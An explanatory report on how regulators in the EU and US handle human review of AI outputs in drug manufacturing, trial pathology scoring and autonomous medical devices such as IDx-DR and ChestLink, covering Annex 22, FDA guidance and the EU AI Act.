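CIOMS recommends giving written instructions to the people who label the test data, and often having more than one person label the same cases. Companies that reuse old labels should leave out any that follow outdated rules. Ideally, the people who label the data should not know about the model that the labels will test. If they see its answers first, they might copy some of its mistakes, which would then count as correct.

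Experts can still disagree when they follow careful procedures. In another part of the AIM-NASH work, three liver pathologists looked at small areas of tissue for ballooned cells. At least one of them saw ballooned cells in 118 areas, but all three saw them in only 65. One pathologist saw ballooning in more areas than either of the others, and so thought the AI had missed a lot of it. All three reviewed the same AI output, but that pathologist judged its overlay adequate in 72% of the areas where they saw ballooning, compared with 96% and 94% for the other two.

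A panel reduces this problem but does not remove it. Pulaski and colleagues also compared the median scores of two panels. The kappa between them was 0.75 for fat and 0.72 for scarring, but only 0.53 for ballooning and 0.44 for inflammation. Pathologists using the AI had a kappa of 0.42 for inflammation against one of these panels, nearly the same as the agreement between the two panels. A model cannot be expected to agree with experts much more than they agree with each other.

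The consequences of expert disagreement differ across the four fields. If experts cannot decide whether an impurity is mutagenic, the company can test it in a laboratory, or show by calculation that the manufacturing process removes nearly all of it. Several codes may suit the same side-effect description, and CIOMS warns that marking a model wrong for choosing a neighbouring code may be unfair. Companies may also want different answers for different purposes. They can flag doubtful duplicates freely if a person will review each pair, but should be stricter if software will delete them automatically.

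Patients' outcomes may eventually settle some disagreements about liver biopsy scores. In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, the tool's more detailed scores predicted how long patients with advanced scarring lived without their disease getting worse. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on whether a pathologist agrees with the score, but most trials end too early to provide it.

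The choice of scorer can change the result of a trial. In a phase 2b trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the central pathologist's scores showed no statistically significant difference between the drug and a placebo in the main outcome. When researchers later rescored the biopsies with the AI alone, they found a statistically significant difference. The AI's greater consistency may have revealed a real benefit, or the pathologist may have been right. A sponsor should therefore have to specify which scores will determine the result before it unblinds the data.

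## Which manufacturing tasks may AI do without a person reviewing the result?

Reviewing every output is hardest in a factory, where a single batch may contain 100,000 vials. The EU's 2025 draft rules would let a model make decisions that affect patients without a person reviewing each one, as long as the company had tested the model thoroughly and it no longer changed. The draft bars generative AI from such decisions, and regulators spent much of 2026 considering whether to relax that ban. FDA has no separate manufacturing rules for AI, but in April 2026 it applied its ordinary rules to a company that had let AI write its factory documents.

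### Which models the EU draft allows

The proposed Annex 22 to the EU's GMP guide would cover AI, adding to Annex 11 on computerised systems in general. EMA's inspectors wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international network of inspection authorities. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* ran from July to October 2025. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that FDA and the British MHRA observed the drafting, and that factories outside the EU must meet EU GMP if they export to the EU.

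PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models that learned from data and that companies use for "critical" tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Deciding whether a vial is cracked is critical, but sorting training slides by topic probably isn't. Models used for critical tasks must be static and deterministic.

A static model does not learn while in use. If a company trains a camera system on photographs of vials, freezes the model in June and installs it over the filling line, it will judge vials the same way in December. A dynamic model keeps learning, for example each time an operator overrules it. It might improve, but it might also learn from careless operators' mistakes, and the company's June tests would no longer show how well it works.

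A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, so the camera system returns the same result if it receives the same photograph twice. The draft calls a model probabilistic if its output can vary for the same input. For example, a language model asked twice why a batch overheated may name the thermostat as the cause in one answer and the operator in the next.

A deterministic model can still be wrong, for example by missing every hairline crack. But an inspector can rerun any of its decisions and get the same answer, and testers can reproduce any fault they find.

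The draft explicitly excludes generative AI, including language models, from critical tasks. Companies may use it for non-critical ones, such as drafting those training slides, but qualified staff must always be responsible for making sure that the output is suitable. The slides would therefore need a person's review, even though a camera could decide which vials reach patients without a person reviewing each decision. The camera could do so because the company can test it in advance on thousands of vials for which it knows the right answer.

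### What the company has to do first

Before testing starts, a domain expert has to approve a detailed description of the model's intended use. For the camera, this would include every kind of vial and defect that might appear, common or rare, and the inputs likely to cause errors. Someone who knows the filling line would know that an air bubble can look like a glass fragment, or that vials sometimes fog up after leaving a cold room.

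The expert also sets the acceptance criteria, the scores the model must reach. These must at least match the performance of the process the model replaces, so the company has to know how well its human inspectors do. Drapeau believes most companies have never measured this. ISPE (2025), a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, pointed out in its comments on the draft that AI may change a process too much for a direct comparison.

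The draft allows separate criteria for subgroups, such as types of defect. The illustrative figures below show why this matters.

| Type of defect | Defective vials in the test | Human inspectors catch | Model catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks | 900 | 810 | 882 |
| Glass fragments | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 890 | 942 |

The model catches more defects overall but misses twice as many glass fragments, which could end up in a patient's vein. It would pass if the expert had set only a minimum overall score.

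The test data must include enough examples of every subgroup. If the company has only 30 vials with a rare defect and the model catches all 30, the model could still miss almost one in ten such vials. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, the company would need about 300, and the model would have to catch them all. The company also has to verify the labels carefully, perhaps by having several experts examine each vial or by sending vials to a laboratory.

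The people who develop the model must never have had access to the test data. If a small company cannot separate its developers from the people with that access, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not. The rule also covers physical objects, so a new photograph of a vial used in training does not normally count as new data. ISPE accepted the principle of independent data but thought these detailed instructions could be very hard to follow, and wanted the final text to let companies choose the method.

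During testing, the system has to record which features of the input led to each decision, and someone has to review those features before the company approves the results. One way to record them is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. It might show that the camera system rejects vials because of a scratch on one tray that happened to hold most of the defective vials in the training photographs. The model could still score well in the test for as long as the company kept using that tray.

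The model should also have a confidence threshold. If its confidence is very low, the company should consider having it return "undecided" instead of a verdict, and in practice an inspector would then examine the vial. If the model returned "undecided" for 0.5% of a batch of 100,000 vials, an inspector who took ten seconds per vial would spend under an hour and a half on them. The threshold doesn't catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

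Once the model is in use, the company has to monitor its performance and the data it receives. Before changing anything that affects the model, including the objects it is used to inspect, the company has to assess whether to retest the model. Using a new glass supplier would require that assessment.

### Checking the people who check the model

The draft asks for human review of a critical model's outputs mainly when the company has tested the model less thoroughly and a person makes the final decision. The company may then need to have someone review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly it tested the model. The European Commission similarly says the annex covers procedures for human review "when necessary".

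A company that chooses this route must describe the reviewer's responsibility in the intended use, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the reviewer's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Factories already test people who inspect vials by eye, using sets that include known defects, and could test people who check a model's results the same way.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, argues in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that showing that a person reviews consistently is harder than testing the model, because most teams have little practice at it. He describes a client whose AI tool classified deviations, which are departures from approved factory procedure. The tool read a description of each deviation and proposed how serious it was, and the quality team approved each classification.

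Every classification looked reasonable, but when Bhandari and the client compared several months of results, they found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low, including some that should have been high. The client had trained it on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site only did packaging. The tool rated events lower when words such as "sterile" were missing. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

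The draft's requirement to monitor input data might have caught this fault earlier, since descriptions from a packaging site look different from those the tool had learned from. ISPE thinks review of every output is often the wrong remedy. It wants companies to be able to use software that flags unusual results for an expert, and to decide how much review a process needs based on its risk. But software that flagged only unusual classifications would also have missed this fault, because "medium" and "low" are ordinary classifications.

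### Should the rules ban generative AI or limit its use?

The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA. One of the main objections was to banning a particular technology outright, according to a conference talk by EMA's Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, reported by Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. Many commenters wanted the rules to depend on what a company uses the AI for and how well it controls the risks.

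ISPE asked regulators to let companies use generative AI and continuously learning models in critical tasks if they can justify the risk. It also objected to sorting tasks into only two groups, preferring several levels of risk, as in FDA's 2025 draft. ICH Q9(R1), the international guideline on quality risk, also treats risk as a matter of degree, and EMA led its latest revision.

ISPE also noted that the EU draft does not explain what makes an impact "direct". For example, an investigator might use a language model to search ten years of deviation reports for events like the one that spoiled a batch. If the model misses the relevant report, the factory may not find the cause and may spoil more batches. But the investigator still draws the conclusion, so a company could argue that the model's impact is indirect. Because the draft does not settle the question, a cautious company would probably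 not use the model at all.

Drapeau points out that factories already manage variation. A potency test that uses living cells gives slightly different results each time. People vary too, and companies train, monitor and reassess them without requiring them to be perfectly consistent. This is a good argument against requiring identical outputs from AI, but it doesn't remove the worry that language models may invent data. Staff can repeat a potency test and measure how widely the results scatter. If a model invents a temperature reading, there is no true value for its answers to scatter around, and the model may give the same invented reading when asked again.

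According to an ISPE article on the Danish Medicines Agency's thinking, regulators' main concern is that language models can present wrong information confidently, and that their training leads them to answer even when they lack the information. The agency's views matter because one of its officials is rapporteur of the group drafting Annex 22, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026).

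Drapeau also explains why the draft's tests would be hard to apply to a language model. A company that buys access to a model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot prove that the model wasn't trained on the test cases. If staff ask the model to explain an answer, the explanation it generates may not describe how it reached that answer. The model can assign high confidence to a false statement. As with devices, the supplier may also change the model without notice.

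Companies could solve some of these problems. The draft accepts test data that a company collects after training, so a company could test a language model on deviation reports that staff wrote after the model's release. It could also run a model with publicly available weights on its own servers, so that no supplier could change it, and set it to always choose the most probable next word, which makes the answers largely repeatable. Such a model would be close to static and deterministic, but the draft would still exclude it because it is a language model.

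Explanations and confidence are harder to fix. Without a confidence score that falls when the model is likely to be wrong, a company can't tell which outputs a person should review. It would have to review all of them or accept mistakes it can't locate.

### The workshop and the delayed final text

In response, EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to its *Good manufacturing practice* page, the consultation had suggested support for allowing generative AI, and the drafting group wanted expert advice on guardrails, which are controls that limit what a model can do or catch its errors. For example, software could block a report if a temperature in it differed from the one in the production database.

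EMA asked the experts how much human review a company would still need with guardrails in place, and what evidence would show that the guardrails worked. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". The draft agenda had speakers from industry and professional associations leading all six topics on the first day, though EMA also invited academics and other regulators. The drafting group then reviewed the contributions in a closed session.

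A month earlier, Cuddy told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group had to decide whether the rules could depend on a model's impact on patients and products, and on how well a company reduces the risks, rather than on whether the model is deterministic. Cuddy also said that commenters wanted clearer expectations for training data. The draft has two sections on test data but none on training data, so it gives companies much more guidance on detecting a badly trained model than on avoiding one.

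Drapeau thinks regulators probably intend to reconsider the ban, because they gathered two days of evidence on guardrails, but EMA has not said that it will. He expects any relaxation to depend on human review, since the draft already lets companies test less if they review more. He thinks a company should qualify each reviewer for a specific task and a specific version of a system, and reassess them if either changes.

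In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets a target of sending the text to the European Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026. But by June, EMA expected publication in early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and it was not known whether the ban would remain.

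### What Purolea did wrong

In April 2026, FDA warned Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a company in Livonia, Michigan, that made homeopathic products, including one for shingles and one for genital herpes. According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), Purolea used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records (the templates that staff follow for each batch), then failed to review the documents for accuracy and compliance.

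Inspectors also found that Purolea had started selling its products without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company said this requirement had never appeared in its AI's output.

Most of the letter concerns problems unrelated to Purolea's use of AI. The inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the factory. Purolea had released products without testing them for harmful microbes and had not properly tested its ingredients, including some at high risk of a kind of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. Its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. FDA also considered Purolea's shingles and herpes products unapproved new drugs. Purolea had already stopped production when FDA sent the letter.

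Even Purolea's violation involving AI broke a 1978 FDA rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. Purolea would have broken the same rule by using unreviewed procedures from a consultant or a textbook.

FDA's warning to Purolea was new in having a separate heading for inappropriate use of AI and in instructing that the quality unit must clear "any output" from an AI agent if the company resumes production. Manufacturing Chemist reports that this is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a GMP deficiency. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), a lawyer says the action does not mean the agency is against AI.

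A warning letter to one company does not set a general rule. But according to National Law Review, Michael Davis, the acting director of FDA's drug centre, later repeated the instruction in general terms and added that FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a GMP violation.

FDA presumably does not mean "any output" to cover every kind of model, because the camera in its own Drug B example checks every vial while staff measure only a sample instead of confirming each verdict. The instruction fits documents and advice from AI agents much better, but its meaning is less clear for an agent that does something in between, such as deciding when staff should clean a machine. National Law Review expects quality staff to be reluctant to reduce their checking while FDA could hold them responsible for the result.

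A reviewer might have read every one of Purolea's procedures, found each one sensible and still not noticed that there was no process validation. Only someone who already knew the requirement would have noticed the omission. Purolea's quality unit could have compared the AI's documents with a list of requirements taken directly from the regulations, but it would have needed someone qualified to draw up the list. FDA advised the company to hire a qualified consultant and have the whole operation audited before trying to resolve its position with the agency.

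### Which tasks need a person each time?

Neither FDA nor the EU draft lists tasks that a model may do alone. The table below applies their requirements to some typical tasks, assuming that the EU adopts its draft unchanged.

| Task | Can the model work without a person reviewing each result? |
|---|---|
| Rejecting cracked vials on the basis of photographs | Yes, if the model is static, deterministic and fully tested |
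| Judging a vial that the model marks "undecided" | No, an inspector should decide |
| Rating how serious a deviation is | Possibly, with a fully tested static model; the EU draft would probably bar a language model |
| Adjusting a mixing process with a model that keeps learning | No, the EU draft bars this even with a reviewer if the task is critical |
| Drafting a procedure or specification | No, the quality unit has to approve each document |
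| Summarising non-critical records with a language model | No, qualified staff must make sure the summary is suitable |
| Releasing a batch | No, the law in both the United States and the EU requires people to approve it |

The rules on using AI to draft procedures could differ between the US and the EU. FDA allows it if the quality unit reviews the result. A cleaning procedure clearly affects product quality, so an EU inspector might consider drafting one critical and object to the use of a language model even if a person approved every line. The company could reply that the impact is indirect because nobody uses the procedure until that person has approved it. The final annex would need to define "direct impact" to settle this.

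Human review is also a small burden for documents of this kind. A factory may use the same procedure for years, and a few hours of an expert's time are minor compared with the harm that a bad procedure could do to every batch. Testing the model in advance as thoroughly as a camera is also impractical, because a procedure for a new process has no single right answer to compare the model's output with.

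It is harder to say whether AI may rate deviations without review. An experienced quality manager can often tell how serious an event is, so a company can build a test set, but descriptions vary from site to site and people may disagree about borderline cases. Bhandari's client had a person approve every rating and still missed the fault for months. Comparing ratings across sites every month would probably protect patients better than a second signature on each one.

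## When may a medical device act without a clinician reviewing its output?

A patient may act on a diagnostic device's answer the same day, whereas a company may still find a cracked vial that a factory camera missed before it hurts anyone. Even so, regulators in the United States and Europe already allow a few devices to give answers that no clinician checks. The best known are an American test for diabetic eye disease and a European program that reports normal chest X-rays. Both do one narrow task and send doubtful cases to a person. Regulators have been slower to accept generative AI devices, which can receive almost any question and answer it in many ways.

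### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose some of their sight each year, although doctors can treat it if they find it early. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend.

IDx-DR moves the examination into the primary care clinic, where staff photograph the patient's eyes and the software checks whether the pictures are good enough. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye doctor; otherwise, the patient should be tested again in a year. FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first AI device in any field of medicine that could give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The maker now sells it as LumineticsCore, according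 to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported the trial behind FDA's decision. At least one author worked for IDx, the device's maker. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. IDx locked the software before the trial started, and the clinics' own staff took the photographs after four hours of training.

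Certified photographers also took wider, three-dimensional pictures of each participant's eyes and scanned the layers of the retina. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images, and its grades were the reference standard, so the software had to match experts who had much better pictures than it did.

The researchers had discussed two targets with FDA. The software had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of people without it (its specificity). The table shows the results for the 819 people with complete data.

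| | Reading centre found more than mild retinopathy | Reading centre did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected it | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not detect it | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The researchers had recruited extra people at higher risk. After they adjusted for this, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7). Both estimates were above their targets, though the true sensitivity could be a little below 85%.

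About 4% of the people the software cleared did have the disease, but it detected all 16 people with the most advanced form. The design of the service limits the harm from missed cases and false alarms. A patient with a milder case has another chance at the next yearly test, and a false alarm leads to an appointment with an eye doctor, who can rule the disease out before anyone treats it.

The software gave no result for 33 people because their photographs were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. If it had guessed, it might have missed the disease in some of those 10. Another 40 people had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

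Abràmoff and colleagues note that in earlier studies eye doctors who examined the retina directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by a similar standard. Many of the patients IDx-DR is meant for would otherwise have had no examination. Its sensitivity of 87% is therefore much easier to accept than it would be if the software were replacing the Wisconsin reading centre.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Sensitivity fell by ten points partly because the reference standard was stricter and partly because newly trained staff took the photographs, of ordinary patients. A regulator relying on the laboratory result would have expected the software to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13%.

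A device built for a narrow task can also miss signs of other diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them because it wasn't designed to look for that. An eye doctor might have noticed it. Patients and clinics therefore need to understand that a clear result covers only diabetic eye disease.

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the manufacturer of IDx-DR contractually accepts liability for the test in place of the clinicians, which is unusual. Other companies have since developed similar tests. FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective trials of a third test, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

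### A program that reports only normal X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in March 2022 as a class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. According to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, ChestLink reports a chest X-ray without any involvement from a radiologist when it is highly certain that there are no abnormalities. A radiologist reads all other X-rays as usual. In *Autonomous Radiology AI*, Hardian Health therefore prefers the term "partial autonomy".

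Before certification, ChestLink ran for more than a year at several pilot sites with radiologists supervising its reports. It processed more than 500,000 X-rays, and Oxipit reported a sensitivity of 99% and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. Oxipit also tests ChestLink on X-rays from each new clinic and evaluates the results before it runs unsupervised there, as *AI Enters the Radiology Department* describes. This helps catch problems with an unfamiliar scanner or an unusual group of patients.

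Researchers in Finland tested the program on 10,000 X-rays from primary care. Oxipit (2022) reported that the program had 99.8% sensitivity for abnormal X-rays and 36.4% specificity, and missed no critical findings. Suppose 1,000 of the X-rays were abnormal. The program would wrongly clear two of them, correctly clear about 3,300 of the 9,000 normal ones, and leave the other 6,700 or so for radiologists.

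IDx-DR gives a result for 96% of patients but misses about one case in eight, while ChestLink leaves most normal X-rays to a radiologist so that it misses almost nothing. The developers' opposite choices make sense because a radiologist would otherwise read the chest X-ray, while many patients who take the eye test would otherwise get no eye exam.

A Danish team evaluated ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reports that it could have taken up to 28% of the normal X-rays off radiologists' lists, and that the researchers found no major mistakes. But a program that made a major mistake on two in every thousand X-rays would have about a 5% chance of making none in a sample of that size. At that rate, a hospital that reads 100,000 chest X-rays a year could see 200 such mistakes. The half-million X-rays from the pilot sites are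 better evidence about rare errors, although they come from the company.

FDA itself reviewed IDx-DR, while a notified body certified ChestLink, a route on which the public often learns less about the evidence. In 2022 Oxipit first published the wrong document as proof of certification, and Hardian Health confirmed the correct document only after seeing it. Sectra, a medical imaging company, has since bought Oxipit, and ChestLink keeps its certificate, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

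### Software that escapes regulation because a clinician can check it

Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. The makers of such software do not need FDA's permission to sell it. FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance from January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version of 29 January, which replaced one that FDA had issued three weeks earlier. To escape regulation, software must meet all four of these criteria:

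1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

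For example, a program that reads a patient's cholesterol levels and lists suitable drugs for the doctor to consider can meet all four criteria. A program that gives the same advice to patients is a device, because patients are not health professionals. If only one option is clinically appropriate, a program that recommends it does not strictly meet the third criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it.

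To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how the software reaches its advice, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical tests. The software should also tell the doctor when patient information is missing or looks wrong. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify, because the doctor would not have time to review the basis for its advice and people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may escape regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours may not.

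The exclusion depends on what the maker intends and explains. Nobody has to show that doctors review the basis for the advice, although FDA notes that some makers may need to test whether users can do so. The software stays excluded even if a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading the explanation. In that case neither FDA nor the doctor has checked the advice, so the patient may have less protection than someone who takes the IDx-DR test.

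FDA's example of radiology reports shows how strictly it applies the first criterion. If a radiologist reads an image and types in the findings, FDA does not intend to regulate software that turns those findings into a summary with a proposed diagnosis. If the software itself finds the abnormalities in the image, it is a device, even if a radiologist checks the whole report.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative devices

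FDA's device centre published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. FDA states that it proposes no change in how the agency regulates these devices or what evidence it expects, and that it does not consider whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

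FDA is considering rating a generative function on two scales, one for how independently the software acts and one for how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The first scale has four levels. The examples in the table come from the discussion paper, except the infusion pump, which is an illustration.

| Level | Who decides what happens next | Example |
|---|---|---|
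| Non-directive information | The user, who weighs the information | A score for the risk of heart disease |
| Action-directing information | The user, after the software recommends a particular step | Advice to go to an emergency department |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | The software, while a clinician watches and can step in | Adjusting an infusion pump while a nurse monitors the patient |
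| Fully autonomous action | The software | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat |

Advice alone can be high-risk. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring devices to market, reports that FDA puts suggesting hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash near the bottom of the grid and telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital near the top. Similarly, without a clinician, prescribing antibiotics for strep throat would be less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

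FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not move a device to a lower level. FDA would want to test whole conversations because they could become more directive as they go on. For example, a chatbot might begin by explaining what causes headaches and end by telling the user to stop taking a medicine. For devices that decide who needs urgent care, FDA would count both missed emergencies and needless trips to hospital as harm.

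FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to tell when an answer is wrong. According to Innolitics, that added risk could raise the rating for consequences. This would differ from the agency's 2025 draft guidance for drugs, in which a person's ability to check an output affects only the model's influence. The difference could confuse a company whose software both measures results in a drug trial and advises patients.

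### Testing a device like a trainee doctor

Researchers could count IDx-DR's mistakes because it had only a few possible answers, but nobody can test every question a patient might type into a chatbot. Medical schools face a similar problem, so they examine students on a sample of knowledge and skills and then supervise them on real patients. FDA is considering a version of this, which it calls a competency-based approach, for generative devices.

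The first stage, benchmarking, happens outside the clinic. The company would test the finished device with the same instructions and controls that customers will use. Many generative devices are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model usually made by another company. Good scores for that model alone would not be enough.

FDA lists ten abilities to test, and a company would choose those relevant to its device. For a chatbot that advises people with diabetes, testers could check whether it recognises dangerously low blood sugar, works out doses correctly for patients with kidney disease, and gives the same advice when someone rephrases the question. They could also try to talk it into discussing matters outside its purpose, a test it could fail either by giving in or by refusing reasonable questions.

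The second stage, clinical confirmation, shows how the device performs in real or realistic care. FDA describes five methods, each more rigorous than the one before:

- The company runs the device on past patients' data.
- The device works in a real clinic, but its outputs stay hidden from the people providing care. FDA calls this shadow deployment.
- Actors play patients and talk to the device.
- Clinicians judge its outputs in real cases.
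- The company runs a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency wants advice on how companies should choose and justify a method.

Many medical questions have no single right answer, so FDA suggests comparing the device either with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. A device could match a typical clinician and still fall well short of a panel, because individual clinicians can disagree with the panel. In the study of AI scores for liver biopsies, individual pathologists agreed with an expert panel on ballooned cells less closely than the AI did.

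FDA would also let a language model grade the answers if it were independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model. That would keep a company from grading its own work, but the grader and the device could still make the same mistakes. Language models from four companies, for example, all made the same mistake about a trial of implanted electrodes.

The comparison with doctors has limits. A trainee spends years under supervision and usually notices when a case is beyond their ability. But a company can test a device on 10,000 questions and repeat the test after every update, which would be impossible with a doctor.

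### Underlying models and agents

FDA proposes voluntary "master files" to fill the gaps in what device makers know about other companies' foundation models. A supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications. According to Innolitics, a file might cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and a promise to announce updates. This resembles what BIO wanted for drug developers. FDA recognises that suppliers have little incentive to take part, and asks what would make such files useful.

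AI agents raise a different problem, because they carry out several steps and use other software with fewer chances for a person to intervene. For example, an agent might read a laboratory result, change a prescription and book a follow-up appointment. If a clinician reviewed only the appointment, a wrong prescription could already be at the pharmacy. FDA asks whether agents need extra testing and oversight, and one of its ten abilities includes stopping for human approval before an irreversible action. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that some agents may not be devices.

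### Responses to the discussion paper

The most discussed suggestion is that FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks regularly or have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. A clinician would then see some of the outputs, usually after patients had received them.

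Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a device on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to such companies, so it has an interest in cheaper approvals, but it is right that a study doesn't test later versions. However, monitoring finds a dangerous fault only after the device has reached patients, which matters much more for insulin doses than for advice about a rash.

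In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that FDA would go through with it. Older FDA guidance already allows data from after launch to fill some gaps, but in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to use it, and she thinks the new monitoring ideas may require a change in the law. She also sees a more basic problem, which is that the paper does not explain how companies should derive the pass marks they must set before testing a device whose outputs vary.

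Covington wants to know which generative functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require, and how the grid relates to FDA's three existing device classes. It thinks formal guidance could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later. In the meantime, companies learned from individual decisions what FDA would accept.

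Few companies want to go first, according to a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive in September 2026. Until FDA explains what it wants, many are building administrative tools that the agency does not regulate. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring but said vendors do not always make sure their products keep working well. She and a patient group, Generation Patient, were concerned about general-purpose chatbots, which people consult about their health although FDA does not regulate them.

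### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's main rule on supervising AI is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

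Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a clinician to review each output of a medical device, although legislators did require a check on individual results from systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match from those systems before anyone acts on it.

A program like ChestLink could therefore probably comply with a human on the loop. Oxipit gives hospitals a page with live updates and daily summaries of the reports that ChestLink issues on its own, according to *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays Without Radiologist Involvement*. A hospital would also need competent staff who check the page and have the authority to overrule reports and switch the program off.

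Most AI medical devices count as high-risk under the EU AI Act because a notified body has to assess them under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. Industry groups lobbied for medical devices to follow the device rules alone, and the European Parliament proposed something similar, but under the final compromise in 2026 their makers will have to meet both sets of rules.

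That compromise became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July. It postpones the high-risk rules, including Article 14, for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Legislators delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

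Until August 2028, the MDR governs whether a device can work without a clinician, and ChestLink has shown that one can. Devices already on the market by that date will not have to meet the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. This may reward companies that launch early and then change little, because a major improvement to the model could make the new rules apply.

The European Commission may also remove duplicate requirements where the device rules already give equal protection. In December 2025 it proposed going further by making the device rules the main framework and limiting how far the AI Act applies to devices. Taylor Wessing advises companies not to treat the extra year as a reason to pause.

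### Drafting a report or issuing it

Suppose a hospital buys two generative programs that write chest X-ray reports. The first gives its draft to a radiologist, who looks at the image, corrects the text and signs it. The second sends its report straight to the patient's doctor. Even if both programs wrote the same words, the first maker would have to show that radiologists using the drafts report at least as accurately as they do without them. The second would have to show that its program is accurate by itself, including on rare diseases and poor images.

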